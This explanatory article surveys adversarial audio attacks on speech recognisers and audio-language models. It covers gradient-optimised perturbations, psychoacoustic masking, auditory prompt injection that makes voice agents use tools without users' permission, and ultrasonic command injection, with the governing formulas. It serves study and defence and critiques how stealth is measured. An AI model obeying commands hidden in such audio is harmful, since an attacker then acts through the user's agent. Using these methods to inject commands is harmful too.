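# Adversarial audio and ambient-sound attacks on multimodal AI models

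## How do AI models take in sound, and what is an attack through it?

Adversarial audio is sound designed to make an AI model misinterpret it in a way an attacker wants. It can be a faint disturbance under a song, or a rasping noise that a phone transcribes as a command but in which its owner hears no words. Research began with speech recognition, the software that turns speech into text. It has since moved on to audio-language models, language models that take sound as input, alone or with text, and answer in text or speech. Some research covers trimodal models, which take in sound, video and text together.

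### From air pressure to the language model

Sound is a change in air pressure, which a microphone turns into a varying voltage. A converter measures the voltage at regular intervals and stores each measurement as an integer. Hugging Face's *Introduction to audio data* gives the example of a five-second sound, which becomes 80,000 values at a sampling rate of 16,000 measurements a second, a common rate for speech. A recording at this rate can hold frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

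Next, software computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment. It slides a short window along the waveform, splits the sound in each window into its component frequencies, and sums the energy within frequency bands. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how human hearing resolves pitch, so they are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a trimodal model from Alibaba, gives typical settings of 25-millisecond windows, a new window every 10 milliseconds, and 128 bands. The question is now a table of about 500 columns with 128 numbers in each.

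The audio encoder, a neural network, turns this table into the numbers the language model takes as input. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder reduces the number of columns sixteenfold and then relates each stretch of sound to the others. It produces one vector (a long list of numbers) for about every 160 milliseconds of sound. The language model receives the whole question as about 31 vectors, in the same sequence as the vectors for any typed words. Everything after the converter is arithmetic, and most of it is smooth, so a small change to one of the 80,000 values shifts the 31 vectors slightly. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate the size of that shift.

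### Transcribing first, or reading the sound directly

Older voice systems keep the language model away from the sound altogether. A speech recogniser writes a transcript, a text-only language model answers it, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. The usual yardstick for the recogniser is the word error rate,

$$\text{word error rate} = 100 \times \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the words that the recogniser got wrong, dropped and added, and $N$ is the number of words in the correct transcript. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list rough rates for good systems of 2023–24: 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 11% on meetings, 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. Recognisers make plenty of mistakes with no attacker about, which is worth remembering when an attack study reports that a system "failed".

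Zeng, Du and colleagues (2024), in *GLM-4-Voice*, criticize the pipeline because it adds delay, compounds errors from stage to stage, and loses the emotion in a voice. Developers still use it widely, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), because its parts can be swapped and it works with any text model.

Models that process sound directly, without a transcript, do so in three ways. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these discrete-token, continuous-feature and hybrid schemes.

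With discrete tokens, the software replaces each encoder vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, and the language model receives that entry's number as if it were a word in an enlarged vocabulary. GLM-4-Voice, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, uses 12.5 tokens per second at 14 bits each, or 175 bits per second, so much of the sound is lost.

Continuous-feature models skip the codebook and hand the encoder's vectors on, often through a small adapter network that maps them into the space of word vectors. Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, write what their model learns as

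$$\mathcal{P}_\theta\big(x_t \mid x_{<t},\ \text{Encoder}_\phi(a)\big),$$

the probability of the next text token $x_t$, given the text so far and the encoded audio $a$; $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the language model and the encoder. Kimi-Audio is a hybrid. As the Kimi Team's *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) explains, it computes discrete tokens and continuous features at the same rate and adds them together. In the comparison in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features* (2025), continuous features did better on most tasks, including transcription, translation and emotion recognition, while discrete tokens won at identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of speech.

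Direct models may differ less from a pipeline than the diagrams suggest. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, built a matching pipeline for each of three direct models by pairing the speech recogniser Whisper with that model's own language model, then compared their answers one by one. Ultravox answered almost exactly as its pipeline did when sorting news stories by topic. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they picked the same wrong label 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its pipeline less closely, with agreement of only 0.54 on judging sentiment. Billa also decoded words of the transcript from the models' internal states, and found that the models needed this text-like information to do their tasks. So some direct models seem to carry a hidden transcript.

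Billa's pipelines also handled background chatter better. When babble was as loud as the speech, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 10.2 percentage points on sentiment, compared with 2.6 for a Whisper pipeline. We can infer little about attacks from this, because babble isn't computed to cause errors the way an attacker's sound is.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

An adversarial example is an input that stays close to a natural one but makes a model give a wrong output. Let $x$ be the original waveform, $\delta$ the perturbation (the change the attacker makes, or the sound the attacker adds), $f$ the model and $t$ the output the attacker wants. A loss function $L$ measures how far the model's output is from $t$. The attacker then solves

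$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon .$$

The attacker tries to bring the output as close as possible to $t$ while keeping the change no larger than $\epsilon$. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes both this targeted attack and an untargeted one, in which the attacker has no particular output in mind and maximises $L(f(x+\delta), y)$, the distance from the correct output $y$. The bound $\epsilon$ is a crude proxy for what people won't notice, because it limits only the size of the change in the waveform, and two changes of equal size can sound very different.

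For an audio-language model, Qwen2-Audio's formula supplies a natural loss. If the attacker wants the answer $t = t_1 t_2 \dots t_n$, then

$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \mathcal{P}_\theta\big(t_k \mid \text{prompt},\, t_{<k},\, \text{Encoder}_\phi(x+\delta)\big),$$

which falls as the wanted answer becomes more probable. Training uses the same quantity. The trainer holds the audio fixed and adjusts the weights; the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the audio.

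The tool for both jobs is the gradient. For the five-second question it is a list of 80,000 slopes, one per sample, each giving the rate at which the loss would change if that sample rose slightly. The attacker moves every sample a small step downhill, trims the result back inside the bound, recomputes the slopes and repeats:

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}_\epsilon\big(\delta - \eta\, \nabla_{\delta} L\big),$$

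with $\eta$ the size of the step. One step rarely suffices. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, found that a single step along the signs of the gradient could garble a transcript but could not produce a chosen phrase. Their successful attack took thousands of small steps. Whenever it found a solution they tightened the bound and searched again, until no quieter solution turned up.

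All this requires the model's weights, and an attacker who has them is called a white-box attacker. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals and must either refine the sound by trial and error, using the model's answers, or build it on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The distinction is less sharp than it sounds because, as Chen and colleagues point out, many companies publish the weights of their audio-language models, or of close relatives of the models they sell.

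Discrete tokens make it harder for an attacker to use gradients. A small change to the input usually leaves the choice of codebook entry the same, until at some point the choice switches abruptly, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. Chen and colleagues got around this by replacing the choice with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, so discrete tokens shouldn't be counted as a defence.

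Studies report results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its aim, but the criteria for success vary. Carlini and Wagner required the output to match the target phrase letter for letter. Other studies accept an answer that a judge finds close enough. Most also report how faint the perturbation is, often as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the original sound's power with the perturbation's, in decibels. A higher ratio means a fainter perturbation. At 20 decibels, the original has a hundred times the perturbation's power.

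Targeted attacks get most of the attention. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks were usually uninteresting for speech-to-text, since an attacker gains little when "test sentence" comes out as "test sentense". That reasoning holds for transcripts, but it is less convincing when a person relies on a model to describe a street or report the sound of breaking glass, because almost any wrong answer could then serve the attacker's purpose.

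### Who attacks, and from where

Some attacks on audio-language models come from the user. In a jailbreak, the user speaks, edits or distorts a request to try to get answers that the model's developer has forbidden. This attacker controls the whole input and does not need to hide the attack from anyone nearby. Jailbreaks are a separate subject, but they matter here mainly because papers often report them alongside attacks on the user.

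A third party who alters a recording has a harder task. They must tamper with a meeting, podcast or video clip before the victim uploads it, without knowing what the victim will ask about it. Chen and colleagues also describe a participant in an online call whose audio reaches the meeting assistant, and a software agent that fetches media from web pages and messages by itself. The attacker does have precise control over the numbers in the file, at least until a service compresses or resamples it.

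In an over-the-air attack, the attacker plays sound near the device and needs no access to any file. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) describes voice as "a broadcast channel open to any attacker" who can make a sound nearby. The sound could come from a loudspeaker in an elevator or a video on another screen. But the room adds echoes and other noises, and the loudspeaker distorts the signal, so the attacker can no longer control the exact samples that reach the model.

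Either kind of third party may just want the answers to be wrong. A more ambitious aim is auditory prompt injection, the use of sound to make a model follow instructions its user never gave. This is possible because a language model does not strictly separate the material it processes from the instructions it follows. Text-based models have this weakness too, but chat software can label a typed request and an attached document differently. Sounds mix in the air, so the user's voice, the television and a stranger at the next table reach the converter as one list of numbers, with no label on any part of it.

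Some developers have also mixed commands and data by design. Qwen2-Audio has one mode for analysing recordings and another for conversation, but Chu and colleagues chose not to put a switch between them, so the model itself must work out which parts of the audio are commands. In their example, a clip of someone typing on a keyboard is followed by a spoken "What is this sound?", and the right response names the keyboard. The typing is data and the question is an instruction, but both are in the same waveform, and the model has only its training to tell them apart. The clip would have worked just as well if a stranger had asked the question. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that perceiving a sound does not establish where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the device, or whether the speaker had any authority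 over it.

### Attacks on speech recognition, 2016–2019

The 2016 study tested whether a phone would obey a spoken command that its owner could not understand. In the black-box version, Carlini and colleagues reduced a command to the features a recogniser typically uses and rebuilt a waveform from those features alone, which removed much of what people rely on to understand speech. They tried the result on the recogniser, adjusted it and tried again. They played three of these mangled commands to two smartphones running Google's speech recognition, from about three metres away in a conference room. The phones correctly interpreted 60% of the mangled commands and 85% of normal ones, while people recruited online understood 41% of the mangled commands and 81% of normal ones.

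Results for individual commands varied widely around those averages. The attack worked well with "OK Google", which the phones recognized 95% of the time and people 22%. "Call 911" had the opposite result, with people understanding it 94% of the time and the phones 40%. Each phone figure is based on only 40 plays, so these results are imprecise.

The white-box version targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, and used gradient descent to build a command out of speech sounds much shorter than a human speaker would make them. Sphinx cared little about the length of each sound, and listeners cared a lot. At first the commands worked only as files. The team then put a real loudspeaker and microphone inside the optimisation loop, playing and re-recording each attempt, and after 32 hours had one command that Sphinx recognised in 82 of 100 plays at half a metre. Of 377 attempts by people to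 write down such commands, one captured the meaning. Everyone could hear that there was a noise, however. The hiding lay in its being unintelligible. (Other researchers soon hid commands in ultrasound, which people do not hear at all.)

Carlini and Wagner tried to hide phrases in sound that people would hear as something else. They took 100 recorded sentences, chose ten incorrect phrases at random for each, and perturbed the recording until DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribed it as the chosen phrase. They succeeded every time. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the original recording, so its peak was roughly a thirty-fifth as high. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, which took a louder perturbation, or transcribe speech as nothing, which took a much quieter one.

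The result showed that the weakness exists in principle, but the attack had severe limits. Adding a little random noise to the altered file destroyed the effect, and so did playing the file through a loudspeaker, as Carlini and Wagner themselves reported. They called the perturbation "nearly inaudible" based on a measure of loudness. A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the perturbations in targeted attacks up to that point. Qin's team tested its own, quieter-sounding attack on human listeners, but used only simulated rooms to test whether the attack survived playback.

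### From transcripts to tool calls

A voice assistant in 2016 could already open a web page or switch a phone to airplane mode on command, so the harm from a hidden command depended on which commands the device accepted. An attack on a recording that someone only wanted transcribed was less worrying because the worst outcome was a wrong transcript.

An audio-language model with tools is not limited to such a fixed set of actions. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* describes its model as an agent that searches the web and calls outside functions on its own, and other systems connect the model to e-mail, household devices or a car. Some systems also keep a memory. Wang and colleagues warn that information which enters an agent's memory from the wrong speaker can influence its reasoning in later conversations.

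Audio-language models are in one respect harder to attack than older speech recognisers. A 2018 recogniser received only a waveform, so an attacker who controlled the waveform controlled the entire input. An audio-language model also reads the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and a request the attacker cannot see, and the perturbation has to override all of them. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes prompt injection a separate problem from the older attacks, because the attacker must steer an open-ended answer while controlling only part of the input. They nevertheless report that altered audio made commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft act without their users' permission. A user who asks such an agent to summarise a recording may therefore be giving whoever made the recording a chance to use the agent's tools.

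## Why can a model react to sound that people do not notice?

A listener and an audio encoder receive the same sound but keep different parts of it. The ear discards much of the sound, in ways that researchers have measured for decades and engineers use to compress music. Encoders discard different parts, so an attacker can look for changes that people don't notice but the encoder keeps.

### What the ear discards

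The hearing threshold is the quietest level at which a person can hear a tone in silence, and it depends on the tone's pitch. It is lowest between about 2,000 and 5,000 Hz and rises steeply towards very low and very high pitches. Young people hear up to about 20,000 Hz, and most people lose the top of that range with age.

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby pitches harder to hear, an effect called masking. A 30-decibel tone at 1,100 Hz is easy to hear alone but inaudible when a 60-decibel tone plays at 1,000 Hz. Masking extends further above the loud sound's pitch than below it. A loud sound can also hide quieter ones for up to about 200 milliseconds after it stops and for a few milliseconds before it starts.

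MP3 compression relies on masking. For each frequency band in each short window of sound, the software calculates a threshold below which nobody would hear a sound, and saves space by storing anything quieter coarsely or not at all. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same procedure to work out where an attacker could add sound that nobody would hear.

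### Why an encoder responds to it

The spectrogram given to a model spaces its frequency bands on the mel scale, which approximates human hearing, but it leaves out masking, the effect by which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies. A quiet band beside a loud one still gets its own value. Most systems also take the logarithm of the energy $E$ in each band. Because the slope of $\log E$ is $1/E$, the same small amount of added energy changes the value about a thousand times as much in a band with a thousandth of the energy. The added sound can therefore change the model's input substantially even when a loud neighbouring band makes it inaudible to a listener.

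The large number of samples in a clip also helps the attacker. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the slope for sample $i$. Suppose all 80,000 slopes of a five-second clip have the same size $g$. If the attacker moves every sample by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps the attack, the total effect is $80{,}000\, g\epsilon$. With random noise of the same strength, most contributions cancel and the typical effect is $\sqrt{80{,}000}\, g\epsilon$, about 280 times smaller. Real slopes differ in size, so the 280 is only an illustration, but this cancellation explains how a model can work despite ordinary hiss and still fail on computed noise that is no louder.

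Ordinary training doesn't remove a model's sensitivity to details that people can't hear, because it rewards correct answers on natural recordings without penalizing the use of those details. Schönherr and colleagues also say that the very large number of weights in a neural network leaves blind spots for an attacker to find.

### Hiding a perturbation under louder sound

Schönherr's team attacked Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, as white-box attackers. They calculated a threshold $H(t,k)$ for each moment $t$ and frequency $k$ of the original recording, and tried to keep the difference between the original spectrum $S$ and the modified spectrum $M$ below it:

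$$20 \log_{10} \frac{|S(t,k) - M(t,k)|}{\max |S|} \le H(t,k).$$

The attack scaled the gradient at each step so that most of the change went where the threshold allowed it. In one example, the recogniser transcribed a newsreader-style sentence about the cost of a Disney project as "I am a space invader coming for you".

Hiding the change made the attack harder. In a trial on 70 utterances with 500 steps each, the transcripts differed from the target in 1.4% of words when the team ignored the hearing thresholds, and in 64% when it applied them. Better timing of the hidden words reduced this to 36%. In both hidden versions, the change could exceed the calculated threshold by up to 20 decibels. With up to 5,000 steps, 91% to 98% of attempts produced exactly the target sentence, depending on the leeway above the threshold and the type of recording.

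The team then asked 22 people to transcribe clips over headphones in a soundproofed room. They got 12.6% of words wrong on both original and altered clips, and nobody made out a hidden command. In a separate test, 27 listeners scored versions of a clip from 0 to 100 against the original, and usually scored the altered versions lower. So people could often hear that something had changed, but did not recognize the change as a sentence.

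Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss function itself when they attacked Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{net}}\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\{\bar p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\, 0\}.$$

The first term falls as the transcript approaches the target $y$. The second averages, over $K$ frequencies, how many decibels the perturbation's level $\bar p_\delta$ rises above the masking threshold $\theta_x$ of the original audio, and any level below the threshold counts as zero. Minimising both terms from the start was difficult, so the team first found a small perturbation that produced the target transcript, then dropped the limit on its size and pushed it under the threshold. They raised the weight $\alpha$ while the attack kept succeeding and lowered it when the attack failed. All 1,000 attempts produced the target sentence.

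In one study, 80 people recruited online listened through headphones to compare the masked attack with Carlini and Wagner's from 2018. The study also tested a version designed to survive the echoes of simulated rooms.

| Listeners' answers | Baseline | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack | Masked attack built for rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% (clean clips) | 66% | 23% | 83% (clean clips: 6%) |
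| Picked out the original from a pair | 50% (guessing) | 82% | 66% | 89% |
| Judged two clips identical | 85% (identical clips) | 24% | 76% | 29% |

Listeners who heard the masked clips alone found them hardly noisier than clean ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. The masked clips were easier to spot next to the originals, where listeners were correct for 66% of pairs. If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs ($2 \times 0.66 - 1 = 0.32$). So "imperceptible" is fair for a person who never hears the original, but it is wrong for the version designed to be played aloud in a room, which needed a stronger perturbation.

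### Three other things that "imperceptible" can mean

Papers use the same word for sound outside the audible range, for changes that pass as something natural, and for sound that people hear but ignore or don't understand.

In the most literal case, people do not notice the sound because its frequency is too high for them to hear. Attackers use ultrasound, above 20,000 Hz, or frequencies just below it, and imperfections in the microphone can turn the signal into speech that the model receives. *Sirens' Whisper* (2026) tested near-ultrasonic jailbreaks on people sitting about a metre from a loudspeaker that played at roughly 70 decibels. In this ABX test, participants heard clips A and B, then said which one matched a third clip, X. X was either background sound alone or background sound with one of six attacks. The study found no evidence in any environment that people could reliably tell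 the difference. The test used a real loudspeaker and a clean control, which supports calling the attacks imperceptible, but the result may not carry over to younger listeners with better high-frequency hearing.

Chen and colleagues disguise their perturbation as room echo. They cut a recording into frames of about 0.2 seconds and apply a short, learned echo to each, starting from the measured echo of a real room and penalising departures from it. A listener may well hear the echo but has little reason to find it suspicious. The paper calls the attack imperceptible, but the researchers did not test it on human listeners. Its signal-to-noise ratios of about 29 decibels compare the attacked clip with a copy that already has the natural echo, so they measure only how much the attack changed that echo. Someone who knew the original recording without echo might notice the added echo at once.

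Some attacks use sound that everyone can hear. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) played commands over a user's own request, some as noise-like sounds and others in a foreign language, in dialect or at unusual speed. In separate questions, they asked 20 volunteers whether they noticed anything odd and whether they understood it. Listeners often noticed the noise-like attacks. They could notice a voice in the foreign, dialect and altered-speed attacks without understanding the command. Such a command is hidden only from people who don't know the language or aren't paying attention, so "not understood" would be a more accurate label.

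*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) measured how noticing, understanding and model errors change with volume. Sixteen people rated videos with added speech, and the trimodal model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered questions about videos with similar additions. With the added speech muted, the attack success rate was already 18.3%, because the model makes mistakes anyway. At a volume setting of 0.05, listeners missed the voice in 77.3% of ratings, and the rate rose only to 21.9%. At 0.25, they noticed it in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%, and the rate reached 32.3%. At 2, they always noticed the voice and usually understood all of it, and the rate was 54.7%. In this study, the added speech raised the attack success rate considerably more when most listeners noticed it but couldn't follow it than when most missed it.

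### What the stealth measures measure

Written as a formula, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_x}{P_\delta},$$

where $P_x$ and $P_\delta$ are the power of the original and of the perturbation. At 29 decibels the ratio is $10^{2.9} \approx 800$, so the perturbation has about 1/800 of the signal's power. Its amplitude is about 1/28 of the signal's, because power goes with the square of amplitude. At 0 decibels the two are equally powerful.

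Some papers instead give a bound on amplitude as a fraction of full scale, the largest value the file can hold. A bound of 0.01 is 40 decibels below full scale, since $20 \log_{10} 0.01 = -40$. But the perturbation can be much less than 40 decibels below the speech, because speech rarely fills the scale. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05 and the perturbation stays at the bound throughout, the signal-to-noise ratio is only $20 \log_{10}(0.05/0.01) \approx 14$ decibels.

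The signal-to-noise ratio is also an average over the whole clip. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on speech recognition, kept its perturbations 27 decibels below the speech, or at about 1/500 of its energy. The noise is spread evenly, so it continues when the speaker pauses and there is no speech to mask it. The paper acknowledges that people may hear a faint hiss in those gaps.

The signal-to-noise ratio also does not account for masking. In Schönherr's experiments, a leeway of 20 decibels above the hearing threshold gave a better ratio (21.8 decibels) than no leeway (19.4), although the perturbation with no leeway stayed closer to the threshold. Listeners slightly preferred the clips with no leeway, but the difference was not significant.

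Scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio ignores differences in overall volume. It splits the altered clip $\hat x$ into a scaled copy of the original and a remainder:

$$x_{\text{target}} = \frac{\langle \hat x, x\rangle}{\|x\|^2}\,x, \qquad \text{SI-SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\|x_{\text{target}}\|^2}{\|\hat x - x_{\text{target}}\|^2}.$$

Both ratios compare waveforms sample by sample, so they can also overstate a change. Delaying a clip by a few milliseconds sharply lowers the ratios, even though the clip sounds the same.

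PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) reflects human hearing more closely. It passes both clips through a model of the ear and predicts how listeners would rate the quality, from about −0.5 to 4.5. It was designed for telephone speech and doesn't suit music or street noise. It also predicts how good speech sounds to listeners, not whether they notice a change. For example, *TransferBreaker*'s clips score a respectable 3.0 even though they may have a hiss.

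Mel-cepstral distance compares the broad shape of two spectra. Software summarises each mel spectrum as a short list of coefficients $c_j$ and calculates, for each window,

$$\text{MCD} = \frac{10}{\ln 10}\sqrt{2\sum_j (c_j - \hat c_j)^2}.$$

A lower distance means a closer match. A thin whistle may barely change the broad shape of the sound and still be easy to hear. Silence can also lower the average distance, and Chen and colleagues suggest that frequent silences explain why their clips of everyday sounds had lower distances than their speech and music.

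Spectrogram LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) treats two spectrograms as pictures and compares how an image-recognition network responds to them. A low value means the pictures look alike, but the clips may still sound different. In *SOUNDBREAK*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report an attack on a trimodal model with an LPIPS of 0.08, which they count as low perceptual distortion. Its scale-invariant ratio was −1.77 decibels, so the part of the altered clip that wasn't the original sound had about 1.5 times the original's power. Listeners are unlikely to miss a sound stronger than the one it accompanies, even if the spectrograms look alike. The study allowed amplitudes of 0.3 to 1.0 of full scale and used no human ratings.

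Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, compared the signal-to-noise ratio and other measures of similarity with 200 volunteers' ratings of 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. On a scale where 1 means that a measure ranks the clips exactly as people do, the signal-to-noise ratio scored 0.18. When people instead chose the closer of two altered versions, it scored 0.26, the best existing measure scored 0.44, and a model trained for the purpose scored 0.65. The alterations imitated types of attack but were not optimised against a model. Some changed the pitch or speed, which ruins the sample-by-sample comparison that the ratio relies on, so the ratio may do better on faint added noise.

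### What a listening test needs

The share of listeners who notice something in an attack clip means little without a clean clip for comparison. In Qin's study, 19% of answers reported noise in clean audio, and that share fell to 6% when the other clips were obviously noisy. People judge a clip partly by what they have just heard. Liu, Li and colleagues do not describe any attack-free trials, so their noticing rates lack this baseline.

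People are also more likely to notice an attack if they are listening for one. An ABX test tells people to hunt for a difference and gives them a reference, so their task is much easier than noticing an attack while chatting to a phone. If they cannot hear a difference, the attack is probably well hidden, provided that the test is large enough. Even if they can, an unsuspecting user might miss it. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested 15 audio and multimedia researchers with good equipment on 12 pairs of clips each. Their average score was not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, though individuals varied widely. But 180 answers leave a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way even if they are all independent, and the paper calls its support for imperceptibility preliminary. In a test closer to everyday use, Liu, Li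 and colleagues had volunteers ask a phone to check the weather and plan a route, without knowing when or in what form an attack would come. However, all the volunteers came from the researchers' own laboratory.

Finally, a listening test should use the playback conditions that the claim covers. Headphones in a quiet room expose faint noise that a busy street would cover. In *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026), on attacks against detectors of fake singing, 20 listeners with a musical background judged 150 clips through loudspeakers and 150 through headphones, both alone and beside the original. Loudspeakers can also expose an attack, because masking works only if the louder sound reaches the ear as calculated. A small speaker with weak bass may play a perturbation but lose the low note meant to mask it.

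## Can sound outside the range of human hearing affect a model?

Attackers can use sound both above and below the range of human hearing. Ultrasound, above about 20,000 Hz, can carry a spoken command that becomes ordinary speech only inside a device's microphone. Infrasound, below about 20 Hz, has made audio-language models answer wrongly, but so far only in a simulation. People can hear it only when it is very loud. The evidence for ultrasound is much stronger because researchers have been testing it on real devices since 2017.

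### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

Ultrasound should never reach a voice assistant's software. Phones commonly sample sound 44,100 or 48,000 times a second, and a filter ahead of the converter removes frequencies too high for that rate. But the signal passes through the microphone and its amplifier before it gets to the filter, and these parts are not perfectly linear: doubling the input does not exactly double the output. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, describe this with a squared term,

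$$s_{\text{out}} = A\,s_{\text{in}} + B\,s_{\text{in}}^2,$$

where $A$ is the ordinary gain and $B$ the size of the nonlinearity. The attacker takes a recorded command $m(t)$ and uses it to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone, called the carrier, at frequency $f_c$. AM radio works the same way:

$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1 + m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t).$$

This signal contains only frequencies close to $f_c$, so nobody nearby hears a voice. Since $\cos^2\theta = \tfrac12(1+\cos 2\theta)$, the squared term becomes

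$$B\,s_{\text{in}}^2 = \frac{B}{2} + B\,m(t) + \frac{B}{2}m^2(t) + \frac{B}{2}\big(1+m(t)\big)^2\cos(4\pi f_c t).$$

The filter removes the linear term $A\,s_{\text{in}}$ and the last part, which lies around twice the carrier frequency. A capacitor blocks the constant $B/2$. The device therefore records the spoken command $m(t)$, which was never audible in the room, with some distortion from $m^2(t)$.

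Zhang's team checked this with a 2,000 Hz tone on a 20,000 Hz carrier. The loudspeaker played only 18,000, 20,000 and 22,000 Hz, but the 2,000 Hz tone appeared in the output of both types of microphone they tried.

The squaring also explains why these attacks need loud ultrasound and usually work only at short range. If the ultrasound arrives with half the amplitude, the recovered command has a quarter of its original amplitude. An attacker can't simply turn up the volume, because loudspeakers are nonlinear too and start to produce an audible version of the command. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes a team that avoided this and reached 7.6 metres by using an array of loudspeakers, each playing only a slice of the command's spectrum.

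None of this depends on the model, which receives speech at ordinary frequencies, as if someone in the room had spoken. Replacing an old speech recogniser with an audio-language model therefore does not remove the vulnerability.

### From special transmitters to the victim's own loudspeaker

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on seven speech recognition systems, using phones, tablets, computers, an Amazon Echo and a car. Inaudible commands started a FaceTime call, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the destination in an Audi's navigation system. The range varied widely by device. An iPhone 4s took commands from 175 centimetres away and the Echo from 165, but a Nexus 5X needed the loudspeaker within 6 centimetres. An iPhone 6 Plus responded only to the wake phrase, "Hey Siri", and only from 2 centimetres. The test conditions favoured the attack, since the device's microphone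 pointed straight at a loudspeaker that produced 125 decibels at 10 centimetres.

Siri also checked whether the wake phrase was in its owner's voice, but the check was weak. When the team trained Siri on one synthetic voice, 35 of 89 other synthetic voices could still wake it. Once awake, it accepted commands in all 89 voices.

Song and Mittal at Princeton worked on the same idea independently. Their paper, *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017), reports success rates of 100% on an Android phone at three metres and 80% on an Echo at two metres.

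Both teams had to put an ultrasonic transmitter near the victim. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu showed in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that the victim's own loudspeaker could do the job, if the victim opened an app, web page or video containing the attack. Ordinary loudspeakers reach only about 22,000 Hz, and the team treated everything above 16,000 Hz as inaudible, which left a band 6,000 Hz wide. That is just enough for a command that Siri recognises, but amplitude modulation needs twice the width, because it puts a copy of the command on each side of the carrier. The team therefore sent only one of the copies:

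$$s_{\text{in}}(t) = \big(1+m(t)\big)\cos(2\pi f_c t) - \hat m(t)\sin(2\pi f_c t),$$

where $\hat m$ is the command with each of its frequencies shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Squaring and filtering this leaves $m + \tfrac12(m^2 + \hat m^2)$, times $B$. The command survives again, with slightly different distortion.

The attack worked on 16 of 17 devices when another device's loudspeaker played the sound, and on 10 when the target's own loudspeaker played it. Using the target's own loudspeaker leaves very little time for a command, because assistants mute or lower their loudspeaker after hearing the wake phrase, sometimes within 0.77 seconds. "Open the door" is short enough to play in that time. The assistant's spoken reply could still alert the owner. In the attacks through the target's own loudspeaker, Xia and colleagues could silence the reply only on three iPhone models, where Siri's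 volume is separate from that of music and videos.

Only the iPhone 6 Plus, which had also given Zhang's team trouble, resisted completely. Xia and colleagues found that its output stayed linear up to 115 decibels, compared with 73 on an iPhone X, and attributed the difference to an amplifier with low gain. The same amplifier also made the phone worse at picking up ordinary speech. Soft speech from two metres away could not activate Siri on it, while the iPhone X responded from more than five metres.

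Zhang's team avoided 18,000 to 20,000 Hz because children can hear that range, but the 2023 attack uses frequencies as low as 16,000 Hz. At those frequencies, the sound must also be quiet to go unnoticed.

Phones let near-ultrasound through partly by design, since some apps use it to exchange data or to synchronise with a television programme. Android 12's compatibility rules (*7.8. Audio*) require phones that declare support for near-ultrasound to have a microphone response between 18,500 and 20,000 Hz no more than 15 decibels below the response at 2,000 Hz. *Design of Acoustic Signal for Positioning of Smart Devices* (2023) reports that, among the common phones tested, Android models recorded evenly up to about 21,200 Hz, while iPhones dropped off sharply above 20,600 Hz. These figures describe what ends up in the recording, but the attack only needs the ultrasound to reach the nonlinear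 part, which comes before the filter. A phone that records nothing at 25,000 Hz may therefore still be vulnerable at that frequency.

*Sirens' Whisper* (March 2026) has since tested near-ultrasound on speech-driven language models. The July 2026 agent study by Liu and colleagues included an ultrasonic variant that few listeners noticed.

### Ultrasound through a table

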